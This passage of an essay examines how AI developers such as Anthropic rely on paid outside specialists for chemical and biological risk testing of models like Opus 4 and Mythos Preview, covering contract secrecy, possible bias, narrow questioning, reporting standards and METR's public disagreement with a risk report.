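Developers rarely publish their contracts with specialists, so outsiders usually don't know how much a specialist was paid or what she is allowed to say afterwards. Payment could bias findings in either direction. A firm that hopes to test the next model may not want to annoy its client, but alarming findings create demand for more testing. Anthropic has also paid for longer studies of tacit knowledge, so some of the research that might settle disputes among specialists depends on a developer's money.

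Anthropic withheld some of its thresholds and results for Opus 4 from the public but shared its complete assessment with the outside organisations that tested the model. Those organisations can therefore tell whether the published summary is fair. They are best placed to object if it isn't, but they can do so publicly only if their contracts allow it.

Consulting specialists only on narrow questions may make it seem that they endorse conclusions they never reached. This worry is only partly justified for Opus 4, because Deloitte's staff had to consider whether releasing the model without stronger safeguards would increase the risk, which is close to the real decision. But the system card condenses their report on two models into three sentences, so readers can't tell whether the staff disagreed among themselves or attached conditions.

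The worry is stronger for Mythos Preview. Specialists rated the model's help and found errors in plans, and Anthropic then concluded that the catastrophic risk from known chemical and biological weapons was "very low but not negligible". That conclusion also depends on how many people would attempt an attack and how well the safeguards work, and a virologist's rating doesn't measure either. The company doesn't claim that the specialists endorsed this conclusion, but a reader who sees a dozen experts mentioned a few pages away may assume that they did.

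The best argument for asking specialists narrow questions is that their answers are reliable. A virologist can judge whether a protocol would work, but her guess about the number of terrorists is little better than anyone else's. When virologists misjudged the Active Site trial, they were answering a question more about beginners than about viruses. Asking specialists to approve a whole release decision could therefore make their advice worse.

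This defence is right about what to ask specialists, but it doesn't protect their answers once they have given them. Epoch AI found that, apart from benchmarks, developers published too little about their biological tests for readers to interpret the results. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) tried to fix this in *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a reporting standard for chemical and biological tests that covers how testers got their results and how those results inform decisions. Two of its authors work at SecureBio, so specialists helped to write the standard. SecureBio also publishes the principles it follows in every assessment, which build on a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum.

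A reviewer with access to confidential material can still disagree in public. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* covered the danger of AI speeding up research, rather than biological risk. Anthropic had argued in February 2026 that the danger was very low, and it gave METR unpublished material to check this. METR said publicly that Anthropic's report did not adequately support its conclusion. Biosecurity specialists could also disagree publicly, without taking on any broader question, if developers let them publish a paragraph in their own words on what they found and what they were not asked.
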